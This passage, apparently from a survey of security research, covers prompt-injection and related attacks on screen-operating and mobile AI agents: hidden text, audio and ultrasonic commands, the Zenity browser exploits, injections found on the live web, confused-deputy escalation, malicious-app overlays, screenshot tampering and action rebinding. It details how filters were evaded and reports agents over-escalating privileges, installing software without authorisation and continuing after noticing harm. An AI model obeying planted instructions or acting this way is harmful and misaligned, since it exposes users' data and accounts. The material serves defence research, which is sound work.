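The best way to hide planted instructions from the user depends on what the agent receives. An agent that reads a page's source code receives the comments and metadata, which don't appear in a screenshot. For an agent that uses screenshots, an attacker can use almost transparent text. If the agent works while its user is asleep, the attacker may not need to hide the text at all.

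On a phone, planted instructions can reach the agent without the user opening anything. *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* (Harvey, 2026) reports a demonstration by SafeBreach Labs in which Gemini read a WhatsApp notification, followed the instructions hidden in it and sent out the user's data.

### Pop-ups and altered images

A pop-up often covers something the agent needs, so the agent has to deal with it before continuing. This makes pop-ups a good place for an attacker's instruction, especially if they resemble messages from the program in use. Jones and colleagues also list tooltips, banners and altered interface elements as ways to show the agent an instruction. A web page can display all of these, and a malicious app already on the device can add invisible overlays and misleading accessibility labels. A filter that checks only a page's text misses words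 that reach the model as pixels.

The attacker can also put an instruction inside a picture. In the invoice example, it could be small print in a supplier's logo. A mail filter that searches the message's text would miss it, but a model that looks at the open message could read it.

Another technique changes an image's pixels slightly, without adding any words. The attacker adjusts the image repeatedly, checking each time whether the model's output is closer to what they want. This is easier with access to the agent's model or a similar one. Shrinking a screenshot, as Claude Code does, may destroy the changes unless the attacker has allowed for it. Written words are harder to disrupt because they only have to stay legible.

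### Sound

Some agents take spoken instructions, which lets anyone near the microphone try to add one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied an attacker who plays a command while the user is talking to the agent. The attacker has no access to the phone's software or the model and doesn't need perfect timing. The microphone records

*y*(*t*) = *x*_b(*t*) + *x*_adv(*t*),

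where *x*_b is the user's speech and *x*_adv is the attacker's sound. The model receives only the sum, so here too the user's words and the attacker's arrive in one stream.

Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of sound that carry commands. Inaudible attacks use frequencies at or above the limit of human hearing, including ultrasound that a microphone's imperfect response turns back into a speech signal. The second kind distorts the command until it resembles background noise. The third uses fast speech, a dialect or a foreign language, so people nearby may hear a voice without understanding it. Some commands begin with a phrase such as "Task updated", which makes them look like a change to the current task.

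The main experiment used 2,160 audio samples and 11 models in a sandbox that recorded which tools each model tried to use. Another model helped judge whether the agent had followed the attacker. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal, averaged 49 percent. It was 82 percent for DolphinAttack, an established ultrasonic method, and 6 percent for whispering. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average rate, at 69 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 27 percent. However, Flash-Lite carried out only 42 percent of users' requests when there was no attack, so its low rate may come from poor understanding of speech more than from resistance to attackers.

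Liu and colleagues also attacked a real Doubao phone, on which ByteDance gave the assistant permission to tap in any app. They played the attack using a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker. Twenty volunteers from their laboratory, all with normal hearing, asked the phone to check the weather and plan a route, without being told when an attack would come. Each completed ten trials with each kind of sound (inaudible, distorted, and dialect or foreign-language speech), for 600 judgments in total. The phone carried out the attacker's command in about 60 percent of the inaudible trials, and few volunteers noticed anything. They often noticed the distorted sounds. With dialects and foreign languages, some heard a voice but could not understand the request.

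In one case the phone turned on live location sharing in a map app and texted the link to the attacker. This happened in an office that is described as noisy in the paper's text but quiet in its illustration, so it is unclear how much background noise there was during the attack.

In a separate test at half a metre, the attack's average success rate fell from 69 percent with the speaker directly in front of the device to 28 percent with it at a right angle. The attack uses specialised equipment, and the few volunteers all came from one laboratory. Liu and colleagues reported the attack to the Doubao team but do not say that the team has confirmed or fixed it.

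They also built a defence that separates overlapping sounds and blocks a command that seems to come from a second speaker. It cut DolphinAttack's average success rate from 82 to 34 percent. But when they added recorded noise from a meeting with several people talking, the defence wrongly blocked 70 of 200 harmless instructions.

### The Zenity demonstrations

In 2026, the cybersecurity company Zenity published two demonstrations of attacks on browsers with built-in agents. These agents usually have less access to a device than agents that control the whole screen, but the first attack reached files on the user's disk.

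Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, published in March, describes an attack on Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. When the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, the agent browses the computer's folders and opens and reads sensitive files. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* adds that the agent sends the contents to the attacker and still gives the user the expected reply. Zenity calls the attack "zero-click" because the user does nothing after asking Comet to accept the invitation.

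A second version of the attack took over the user's account on 1Password, a password manager. The user had already unlocked the vault and the agent could use it, so the attack did not have to break into 1Password. According to The Decoder, Zenity attributes the problem to "intent collision", meaning that the agent can't separate what the user wants from what the attacker has written. Perplexity fixed the problem in the browser before Zenity published its findings, but The Decoder notes that some of the two companies' fixes were optional, so users who kept the default settings remained exposed.

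The August demonstration targeted OpenAI's browser, Atlas, which Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls the most hardened agentic browser the lab had tested. Atlas could not open local files, and it asked for confirmation before sensitive actions. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link posted on X. Atlas followed hidden instructions on the linked page to open WhatsApp's website, where the user was already logged in, and message every contact. The message invited each contact to sign up for the same newsletter, so the attack could spread to any contact who asked a similar agent to sign up.

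The researchers designed the hidden instructions to get past Atlas's filters, which caught only threats written in English. They also included false statements on the page that Atlas was in a test environment and that the WhatsApp users were fake. WhatsApp's encryption held but didn't stop the attack, because the messages came from the user's own session.

In another test, Atlas changed the delivery address on an Amazon account and put a tablet in the basket. OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase, so the researchers had it ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order, and Rufus did. The safeguards controlled what Atlas could click but did not stop it from asking another program to complete the purchase.

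Zenity told OpenAI about the attacks in January. OpenAI says it strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in 2026 and extended them to browsing in the ChatGPT app. It had also announced that it would discontinue Atlas on 9 August. SecurityWeek says there is no easy patch because the attacks use the browser's intended ability to read pages and act on different sites.

### Planted instructions on the live web

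Researchers staged all the attacks described so far. There is also evidence that other people have placed injections on the public web, but it provides much less information about whether they work.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Searching for typical phrases mostly turned up articles about prompt injection. Google used Gemini to classify the results and had people check them. Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI agents stay away. A small number were meant to steal data, and several were meant to delete the reader's files, but these were generally crude. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase may have started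 from a very small number. The archive also leaves out most social media, where Zenity planted its link to the trap for Atlas.

Help Net Security reports that the security company Forcepoint found a live web page containing a complete PayPal transaction and step-by-step directions for an agent able to make payments. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tools. In December 2025, Unit 42 found a scam advertisement with hidden text telling an AI reviewer that a compliance team had already approved it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked on a deployed reviewer. Searching web pages can find injections, but showing that an agent followed one requires records from the agent or the victim.

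A case from December 2026 has better evidence of who was responsible, because the company admitted sending the prompts. A developer was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool through an AI agent when some of his ordinary queries began to fail. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the server instead sent the agent requests for his login name, the computer's public address, the agent's model and its instructions. The developer checked the server's certificate, which was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. Alibaba Cloud called the responses a security measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending such prompts.

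By the definition above, this was an injection, whatever its purpose. Alibaba Cloud was a supplier the developer had chosen, and it may have had a legitimate reason to investigate unusual traffic, but he had asked it to answer queries about his cloud account and had not authorised it to question his agent. The valid certificate proved where the response came from but gave Alibaba Cloud no right to direct the agent. The developer supplied none of the information, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had done so. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

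## Privilege escalation through an agent

In operating-system security, privilege escalation means that a process gains rights nobody gave it. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two directions in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. Escalation is vertical when, on a system such as Linux, a user with few rights becomes root, for example by exploiting a bug in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It is horizontal if the user instead reaches another ordinary user's files. Either way, the attacker has bypassed a rule, usually through a bug that someone can find and fix.

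A hijacked agent often breaks no permission rules. In the attack on the invoice agent, the user's account had permission to list the folder and send the file out. Even if the agent then used passwordless `sudo` to become root, the owner's own settings would allow it. The laptop's logs would show only permitted actions, but the stranger would still have an invoice they had no right to see.

### The confused deputy

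This problem is much older than language models. In 1988 Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, described events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. University of Texas course slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, set out the attack that this made possible:

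1. The compiler records each user's processor time in a billing file, so it has permission to write to that file. Ordinary users do not.
2. A user runs the compiler and gives the billing file as the place for the debugging output.
3. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write to the billing file, and it may.
4. The compiler overwrites the bills with debugging output.

A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The slides trace the problem to a compiler that has two sources of authority. It is allowed to write to the user's directory because it is working for the user, and to the billing file because it has its own job to do. When it opens a file, nothing records which of these reasons applies.

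The incident convinced Hardy that capabilities were necessary. A capability is a reference to a resource that also carries the permission to use it. If users had to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, they could only choose a file they could already write to. The Open dialog on macOS works similarly.

Capabilities help less with an agent. In the invoice example, the user has already given the agent the invoices folder and perhaps a way to send mail. The stranger doesn't name a file or hand anything over, and only influences how the agent combines what the user provided. The compiler's confusion was also limited to one parameter, the file name, which a programmer could check separately, whereas an agent receives the stranger's words in the same context it uses for every decision.

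An Android app without permission to read the phone's location might get it through the system's settings app, which then acts as a confused deputy. Two apps can also collude. Ji and colleagues give the example of an app that can read mail credentials and passes them to another that has internet access. The invoice agent has both abilities in one program, so an attacker who can influence it doesn't need a second app.

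One agent can also be another agent's deputy. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to each other. In their attack, the user installs a third-party search agent with hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The search agent has no tool for opening doors, but the household's smart lock agent receives the message and opens the door. Ji and colleagues also found that instructions planted in search results could make a benign search agent send the same request. These agents called tools rather than operating a screen, but the attack resembles Zenity's, in which Atlas got Amazon's shopping assistant to place an order.

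### Two definitions from 2026

The agent has permission for everything it does in these attacks, so escalation can't be defined by the agent's permissions alone. Two papers from 2026 offer different definitions. One compares the agent's actions with the user's request, and the other looks at who influenced each action.

The request-based definition comes from Ji and colleagues. For a request *q*, let *T*_q be the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it. Each action includes its arguments, such as the file or recipient, and messages to other agents count as actions. An action *a* is privilege escalation if

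*a* ∉ *T*_q.

Ji and colleagues call *T*_q "oracle-defined", meaning that it is the list an all-knowing judge would write. They acknowledge that this list is often unknown in advance.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose the influence-based definition. Let *I*(*a*) be the set of principals who influenced action *a*, and let *P*ₜ(*u*, *a*) be true if principal *u* has permission for *a* at time *t*, when the agent carries it out. The action escalates privilege if

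*P*ₜ(*u*, *a*) is false for at least one *u* in *I*(*a*).

Someone can influence an agent's action by supplying a value that the action uses or by helping to determine which action the agent takes. In one example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report. Ben supplies only the status, but he and Ava both need permission to update the record. This requirement applies whether or not Ben's report contains an injection, so nobody has to guess his motives.

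The same text can lead to escalation or not, depending on who wrote it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt use this to prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee against escalation if it has access only to the user's request and the model's input. Suppose a document leads the agent to an action that only one of two people is authorised to perform. If either person could have written exactly the same document, the rule receives the same input in both cases and has to give the same answer. Allowing the action permits escalation if the unauthorised person wrote the document, while refusing it blocks a legitimate action if the authorised person did, so the rule also needs the author's identity as an input.

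Records of authorship can be wrong or incomplete. If Ava copies a stranger's text into a new document, the system may list only Ava as its author. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also describe an attacker who controls a message gateway and forwards one honest message while withholding another that conflicts with it. This changes what the agent does, although the attacker has written nothing. An agent that operates a screen lacks authorship information from the start, because a screenshot doesn't record who wrote the words in it.

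### Four test cases

The definitions agree about the most obvious attack but differ on cases that are common in ordinary use.

| Case | Request-based definition | Influence-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's mail causes a deletion | Escalation | Escalation |
| An app without SMS permission gets a text message sent | Escalation, if the user didn't ask for that message | Escalation, if the system treats the app as a principal |
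| An agent uses administrator rights where ordinary ones suffice | Usually escalation | Not escalation, if only the user influenced the agent |
| A stranger's question shapes a reply that the user requested | Not escalation | Escalation, if sending mail needs the stranger's permission too |

Suppose the stranger's email makes the invoice agent delete the folder. The user asked only for filing, and the stranger has no right to delete the user's files. But if the email comes from a colleague who may delete files in a shared folder, everyone who influenced the action had permission for it, so it is not escalation under the influence-based definition. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt accept this result because an adversary may use authority it already holds. The user has still lost the files, so the definition is too narrow when the attacker is an insider. The request-based definition covers the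 colleague's attack, but it can be too broad in other cases. If the agent looks in the wrong folder before it finds the right one, the extra step is outside *T*_q and counts as escalation even though it does no damage.

A game without permission to send texts could display an instruction to send one, and the agent could follow it using its own access. Under the request-based definition, this is escalation unless the user asked for the message. It is still escalation if the user asked for a text to John and the game gets the agent to change the number, because the number is one of the action's arguments. The definition has to cover the effect of a tap as well as the tap the agent chose, because action rebinding can make them differ.

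The influence-based definition gives the expected answer only if the system records the game, or its developer, as the author of the instruction. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt apply separate rules about visibility and consent to messages. Their proof that their system prevents escalation covers messages only if each principal has a permission for sending them. Android already has such a permission for apps, so an implementation could use it.

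Suppose the user asks the agent to install a small program for renaming invoices. The agent could install it for that user alone, but it uses `sudo` to install it for everyone, without any prompting from an outsider. The administrator command isn't needed, so it would normally fall outside *T*_q. However, Ji and colleagues' study leaves this case out because it assumes that agents escalate only when an outsider's input prompts them to. Their formula is also ambiguous here, because if one administrator command replaces three ordinary ones, the smallest set of actions may be the one with the greatest privilege.

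Under the influence-based definition, the command is not escalation, because the user is allowed to use `sudo` and nobody else influenced the agent. If the agent got the command from an installation guide on the web, the guide's author is an influencing principal, so the same command counts as escalation. The definition therefore misses escalation caused by the agent's own carelessness, and it arguably wrongly includes commands the agent takes from an honest guide.

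Suppose a user asks the agent to answer a supplier who wants to know when an invoice will be paid. The reply has to depend on the supplier's question. The request-based definition allows this, but nobody can write out *T*_q, which includes the text of the reply, until someone has read the question. Ji and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit such a gap. In their example, the owner of a smart home asks an agent to grant door access to their daughter, whose ID is in a recent message. The agent fixes a correct plan before reading the message. An attacker then adds text with a different ID to the message. The agent follows the steps the owner wanted, but with the wrong ID, so it grants access to the attacker.

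Taken literally, the influence-based definition counts every reply an agent sends to a stranger as escalation, because the stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account. Treating messages separately avoids this result, but it also means the proof doesn't cover an agent that emails last month's invoice to an attacker. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt state that their theorem is not about stolen data.

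Filing an invoice is harder to accommodate because it changes the user's folder rather than just sending a message. The supplier influences what the agent saves there but has no permission to write to the folder, so the task counts as escalation even when the supplier is honest. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest that an agent can sometimes act before it reads other people's material, but they acknowledge that no ordering helps when a single action needs information from people who don't all have permission for that action. The user could explicitly delegate the missing permission, but the researchers' implementation doesn't support this yet. The definition fits an office where Ava and Ben both have accounts better than it fits a mailbox that anyone can write to.

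### Over-privileged tool selection

An agent can use more authority than it needs even when no attacker is involved. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. It defines an agent's choice of tool as over-privileged if a tool with lower privileges would also complete the task and the agent has not yet ruled that tool out. This definition compares privilege levels directly, so the unnecessary `sudo` counts as over-privileged whether or not anyone influenced the agent.

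The benchmark has 544 scenarios in eight areas, including databases, health care and cloud infrastructure. In each scenario, the agent gets a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also search the user's email and files. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task on its own. The agent has up to five turns. Some calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to privileges, such as a lost connection.

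Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool too early in more than 30 percent of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were each below 10 percent, while Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9 percent. It chose tools that bypassed a safety check in 87 percent of the relevant scenarios, but tools that affected more users or systems than necessary in only 37 percent.

Failures made GPT-5.2 more likely to use a higher-privilege tool. It started with one in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying a single lower-privilege tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. A third suitable tool was available, and a lost connection does not justify using an administrator's account. However, a person might also try something different after two failures, and the agent can't tell from a temporary error how long it will last.

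The agents called simulated tools and didn't operate a device. The experiment also deliberately introduced errors, and only in the lower-privilege tools, so the rates measure a tendency but don't predict how often it will appear in daily use. The tendency matters more on a real computer, where the same shell often provides both the ordinary option and the more powerful one.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety-training method to two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on a separate test of harmful requests fell from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Instructing models to prefer minimal privileges reduced the rate, but less so after tools began to fail. Training on privilege choices directly worked better. They trained Qwen3-8B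 on worked examples and then with rewards that penalised early escalation, and its rate fell to 27.0 percent of scenarios with little loss on general tests.

Some evidence also comes from agents that operate computers. In *Towards Capable and Secure Autonomous Computer-Use Agents (Student Abstract)*, Mahdy and Rubio-Medrano (2026) evaluated agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and open-source projects and observed unauthorised software installation at a rate of 100 percent in certain tasks. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in tests.

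### Harmless requests that end in harm

In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when the user's request is harmless but carrying it out leads to harm. Their benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 handwritten tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, which the agents operated from screenshots. In 159 tasks, the danger is already in the environment, such as a phishing page or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141, the harm comes from the agent's own actions, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords to someone outside the company.

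Many tasks involve an attacker other than the user. The malicious pop-ups are injections, and some tasks include a script written to do damage. The results cover both these attacks and the agent's own carelessness.

Each agent attempted every task three times, and Ding and colleagues counted the attack as successful if harm occurred in any run. In a phishing task, for example, the agent had to submit personal information, not just open the page. A click determined the result in the pop-up tasks. In the others, a language model judged the runs using written descriptions of the harm, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human experts.

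All the open-source agents caused harm in more than 90 percent of the tasks, compared with 73 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 48 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. These figures count the worst of three runs, so they are higher than the risk of a single attempt. Opus caused harm in all three runs on 89 tasks, about 30 percent of the total. Both Claude models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

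When the Claude models refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step. They rarely stopped later, even if something harmful appeared. In the tasks with malicious code, both models read a project's instructions and ran its setup scripts without reading the scripts themselves. Opus was more careful with a script attached to an email. It printed the contents first and noticed a function named `exfiltrate_key`. In other tasks it recognised the problem but carried on. For example, it identified a website as a gambling site and still wrote a guide to trading strategies for it.

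Writing the gambling guide can be harmful without being escalation. If the user asked for it, writing it is within the request, and the user has every right to create a document. The setup scripts are harder to classify. Running a script may be a necessary part of installing a project, so the command can belong to *T*_q even if the script steals a password. An observer has to look at what the script does as well as the command that started it. Under the influence-based definition, running the script is escalation because the project's author influenced the command and has no right to run programs on the user's computer, but running an honest project's script is escalation for the same reason.

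Dividing the work among several models increased the rate of harm. When GPT-5 split each task into smaller steps and Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried them out on the screen, the rate rose to 92.7 percent, from 73 percent for Sonnet alone. To find out why, Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but not when working with GPT-5. They then gave Sonnet alone either the original request or the full list of smaller steps. It caused harm in 27.9 percent of tasks with the original request and 79.1 percent with the list. The gap is probably smaller across the whole benchmark, because they had selected tasks on which the two arrangements gave different results. Still, it is plausible that splitting a task makes harm harder to recognize, because a model that receives only "type the username" has little information for judging whether the step is safe.

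Warnings and monitoring helped some agents. On 50 tasks that Opus had failed in all three runs, an added instruction to check for harm reduced Opus's failure rate from 100 to 50 percent and Sonnet's from 98 to 84 percent. A monitoring system called MirrorGuard reduced an open-source agent's failure rate from 100 to 24 percent on the same tasks, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks in a separate test.

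### Old attacks without the old protections

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, argue that many attacks on agents are old attacks on systems that lack the established protections against them. Ring 0 is the processor mode with the most privileges, in which an operating system's kernel usually runs. The comparison applies inside the agent, where the user's request, a downloaded file and a stranger's email can all lead to actions with the user's full authority. An agent under an ordinary account doesn't literally run in ring 0, and the operating system still limits what it can do.

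Li and colleagues looked in current agents for 116 mechanisms described in operating-system textbooks. They found that 65 were missing, most of them protections such as separate privilege levels and resource limits. Only 11 existed in essentially the same form. They see indirect prompt injection as both a confused deputy attack and a case of untrusted input taking control of what a program does next. They describe the poisoning of an agent's memory as tampering with an unprotected store. They conclude that defending against these attacks requires only the missing mechanisms, not new theory.

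The researchers tested 25 of the mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are command-line agents for programmers. When a file tool refused to write to a protected place, the agent could still write there through the shell. Subagents, which work on parts of a task, inherited their parent's permissions. These experiments support the claim that protection inside the agents is weak, but most of the other verdicts rest on documentation and the researchers' own analysis. The researchers also excluded agents that operate a screen and didn't measure how often attacks succeed.

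Li and colleagues identify five problems to which existing defences do not transfer directly. For example, an agent may keep its audit log in a file that it can change, and it receives tool errors as text that an attacker may be able to write. The agents also lack a trusted clock. A false date in a note changed no decisions in 30 runs, because the agents could check the computer's clock, but they accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs of another test.

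The argument is strongest where an old mechanism applies directly, as when a separate account limits an agent just as it limits any other program. It is weaker where the agent has a legitimate use for a stranger's words. An operating system can mark part of the memory as data so that the processor won't execute it, but it has no similar way to mark a sentence that should influence a reply and nothing else. Li and colleagues treat the model as the agent's processor and leave it out of their map, although the confusion between data and instructions occurs in the model.

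Older protections can also keep their drawbacks when applied to agents. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt trace their rule to one that the computer scientist Kenneth Biba described in the 1970s, under which a program that reads less trusted information can lose authority but never gain it. They note that LOMAC, a system that brought the rule to ordinary computers in 2000, exposed the same conflict between security and usefulness. Under their version, the invoice agent would lose permission to write to the invoices folder as soon as it opened the first supplier's email.

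## Malicious apps on the same device

A malicious app on the user's phone has more ways to interfere with a mobile agent than a stranger who can only send the user email. Suppose the user keeps notes about invoices in a free app from a malicious developer. Android won't let the app send texts, delete photos or buy anything. The agent can do all of these by operating other apps, so the developer tries to trick it into doing them on the app's behalf, which would make the agent a "confused deputy".

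Zhang and colleagues built seven attacks of this kind and tested them on five open-source frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. All five run the agent on a computer and control the phone through ADB. The researchers ran each attack 20 times per agent on phones that weren't rooted. Mobile-Agent-v3 was vulnerable to all seven attacks, and the other four frameworks were each vulnerable to six.

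| Attack | What the malicious app needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faint text over the screen | Permission to draw over other apps | Six models read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials at 2 percent opacity |
| Text behind the screen's rounded corners | Permission to draw over other apps | All five agents read it |
| Fake login screen | An accessibility service | All five agents entered the user's credentials in every trial |
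| Altered screenshot | Access to shared storage | Four agents read the altered content in 19 or 20 of 20 trials |
| Intercepted text input | No permission | The app captured the text in every trial with three agents |
| Recorded typing | An accessibility service | The app captured the text in every trial with all five agents |
| Commands on the connected computer | Depends on how the attacker's text reaches the agent | The command ran in every trial with four agents |

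Zhang and colleagues counted attacks using faint text, hidden corners and altered screenshots as successful if the model read the attacker's content. They did not measure how often an agent would obey that content, which depends on the model and the wording.

### Content that the agent sees and the user doesn't

The malicious app displays faint text in a transparent window that covers the whole screen and lets touches pass through, so the phone works as usual. Zhang and colleagues put the limit of what people can see at about 5 percent opacity. They take that figure from older vision research and report no test with phone users, so the claim that people miss the text is less certain than the claim that models can read it.

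Rounded corners can hide text because a screenshot still includes the parts of the image that the display cuts off. If a corner has radius *R*, the width of the hidden strip at a distance *y* below the top edge is

*w* = *R* − √(*R*² − (*R* − *y*)²).

On a Google Pixel 4, *R* is 132 pixels. Twelve pixels below the edge, the hidden strip is just under 80 pixels wide, enough for a short instruction. The cut-out around a front camera also hides pixels that appear in screenshots.

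A malicious app might be able to show the agent content without running. *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks against Multi-modal Mobile GUI* (Yang, Lin et al., 2024) considers attackers who hide content in an app's icon or in a wallpaper.

The user can see the fake login screen too, but the agent can't tell which app drew it. In the test, the malicious app detected that WeChat had opened and covered it with an imitation within 50 milliseconds. The agents had the user's credentials because the request included them. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent lacks the suspicion a person might feel at an unexpected login screen. They didn't test people, though, and such imitations fool people too.

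Agents that read the accessibility tree can receive text that never appears on the screen. Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not an A11y* with an app they wrote called Paper Reviewer. The user asked the agent only to open the app and summarise it. The app displayed harmless text, but its tree had an extra element with an instruction to open the phone's settings, find the build number and include it in the answer. An app needs no permission to add such text, because it supplies the labels in its own windows. However, the attack requires the agent to open the malicious app.

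In the framework MobileRun, the attack succeeded in 95 percent of 20 trials with the model Gemma4:31B and 65 percent with Qwen3.6:35B. In another framework, Mobile-Use, it succeeded in four of five trials with Gemma and two of five with Qwen. The Qwen agent took at least one step towards the build number in four of those five trials, so not all of its failures were refusals. The differences between frameworks are uncertain with so few trials, but the attack succeeded at least once with every combination of framework and model.

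Screenshots did little to stop the attack, even though the hidden text doesn't appear in them. Deivasigamani and colleagues tested MobileRun with and without screenshots. With Gemma, the attack succeeded in nine of ten trials without screenshots and all ten with them. With Qwen, it succeeded in seven trials without screenshots and six with them. When screenshots were included, the model received both the image and the text description of the screen, but the framework had no rule for what to do when they disagreed.

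Apps can also target an agent while it is working in another app. A notification containing the same kind of instruction succeeded in 80 percent of MobileRun trials with Gemma and 25 percent with Qwen. A window that Chrome displayed while the agent was reading Telegram succeeded in 50 percent of trials with Gemma and 5 percent with Qwen. An app needs the user's permission to post notifications on recent versions of Android, and a separate permission to draw over other apps.

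Relying on screenshots instead of the tree exchanges one weakness for another. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested nine mobile agents against 11 kinds of attack, mostly with ten trials each, and found that an agent was vulnerable to 6.3 of them on average. One commercial product, which they call Agent-D, could use either screenshots or the tree. With screenshots, on-screen instructions diverted it in eight of ten trials, and extra elements in the tree disrupted it in two. With the tree, the on-screen instructions never worked, but the extra elements disrupted it in nine trials. The disruption usually just stopped the task, which is less serious than making the agent work for the attacker.

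### Channels that other apps can reach

An agent on a connected computer needs to get screenshots from the phone and send text back. Android has no dedicated interface for this, so developers use debugging tools and other general-purpose channels. Other apps on the phone can access some of these channels.

Four of the frameworks that Zhang and colleagues tested save each screenshot as a file in the phone's shared storage, then copy it to the computer. An app with access to that storage can change the file before it is copied. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program relies on something after another party has had a chance to change it. In their tests, the gap between saving a screenshot and starting to copy it ranged from 50 to 500 milliseconds and averaged about 210. Their malicious app checked for a new file every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Mobile-Agent-v3 had the longest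 gap because its code includes a deliberate half-second delay. The attack didn't work on MobA, which sends the image straight to the computer without creating a file.

The text an agent types can also leak. Open-AutoGLM sends this text as a broadcast, which any app on the phone can register to receive, so a malicious app can read a password or payment amount without any permissions. MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3 use broadcasts only for characters that the ordinary ADB text command can't handle, such as Chinese ones. The test task included a name with such characters, so the attack's perfect success rate against these two agents doesn't apply to someone who types only plain English. AppAgent and AppAgentX don't use broadcasts.

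A malicious accessibility service could record the text that all five agents entered. It could also record what a person types, so this attack is less specific to agents than the others. An agent adds to the risk mainly by typing credentials that the user would otherwise have entered on another device or left to a password manager.

The most serious attack in the set uses the phone to run a program on the computer. To type something on the phone, the agent's software joins the model's text to a fixed command and passes the result to the computer's shell. The shell gives some characters a special meaning, so the text can end one command and begin another. An attacker can therefore run a program on the computer by getting the model to copy the right words from the phone's screen. Developers can avoid this ordinary programming error by passing the text separately from the command or, as Open-AutoGLM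 does, by encoding the text first.

Zhang and colleagues also combined several attacks against AppAgent. The user asked the agent to send a WeChat message. Faint text on the screen contained a false notice that the network was synchronising and an instruction to wait three seconds before taking the next screenshot. The agent waited, giving the malicious app more time to alter a screenshot. The altered image contained an instruction to type different text, which ran a harmless command on the computer when the agent entered it. Although the paper's abstract describes command execution without privileged permissions, this demonstration needed permission to draw over apps and to change files in shared storage. It was a single case study without a success rate.

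### Taps that land in the wrong app

A malicious app can also interfere with an agent's taps without changing what the agent observes. Wu and colleagues tried this with an invisible window that caught a tap meant for the button underneath, and with a pop-up that appeared a few milliseconds before the tap. Each method worked on seven of the nine agents. In both cases the agent tapped something the attacker had made, which could then show a phishing page.

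In action rebinding, an attacker changes the screen after the agent has looked at it but before it acts, so that a tap meant for a harmless button presses a sensitive one in another app. The attack exploits the assumption that the screen the agent acts on is the same as the one it observed, which *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes as "visual atomicity". Android doesn't guarantee this, because it delivers a tap to whatever is at those coordinates when the tap arrives. Even without an attacker, an incoming phone call can make an agent press the wrong button.

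Let *T*ₒ be the time at which the agent captures the screen and *T*ₐ the time at which it taps. The window between observation and action is

*W* = *T*ₐ − *T*ₒ.

If the malicious app switches to the target app at time *T*ₛ, the attack requires

*T*ₒ < *T*ₛ < *T*ₐ,

and the target app has to finish appearing before the tap. Suppose the user asks an agent to write a note in the malicious notes app. The agent in this example has the average times that Qian and colleagues measured for AutoGLM in one of their tests.

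- **0 seconds:** The agent opens the notes app, which shows an ordinary "new note" button.
- **0.42 seconds:** The agent captures the screen, and the model starts working out where to tap.
- **2 seconds:** The notes app opens a shopping app on a page whose "buy" button is in the same place.
- **4.60 seconds:** The agent taps where it saw "new note". Android delivers the tap to the shopping app, which places the order.

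The window for this attack is 4.18 seconds. The model chose the right action for the screen it saw, and the notes app contained no hidden instruction for a filter to find. The app also didn't need permission to make purchases or to draw over the shopping app, because Android lets an app that is in use open another one, as when a user taps a link to a map.

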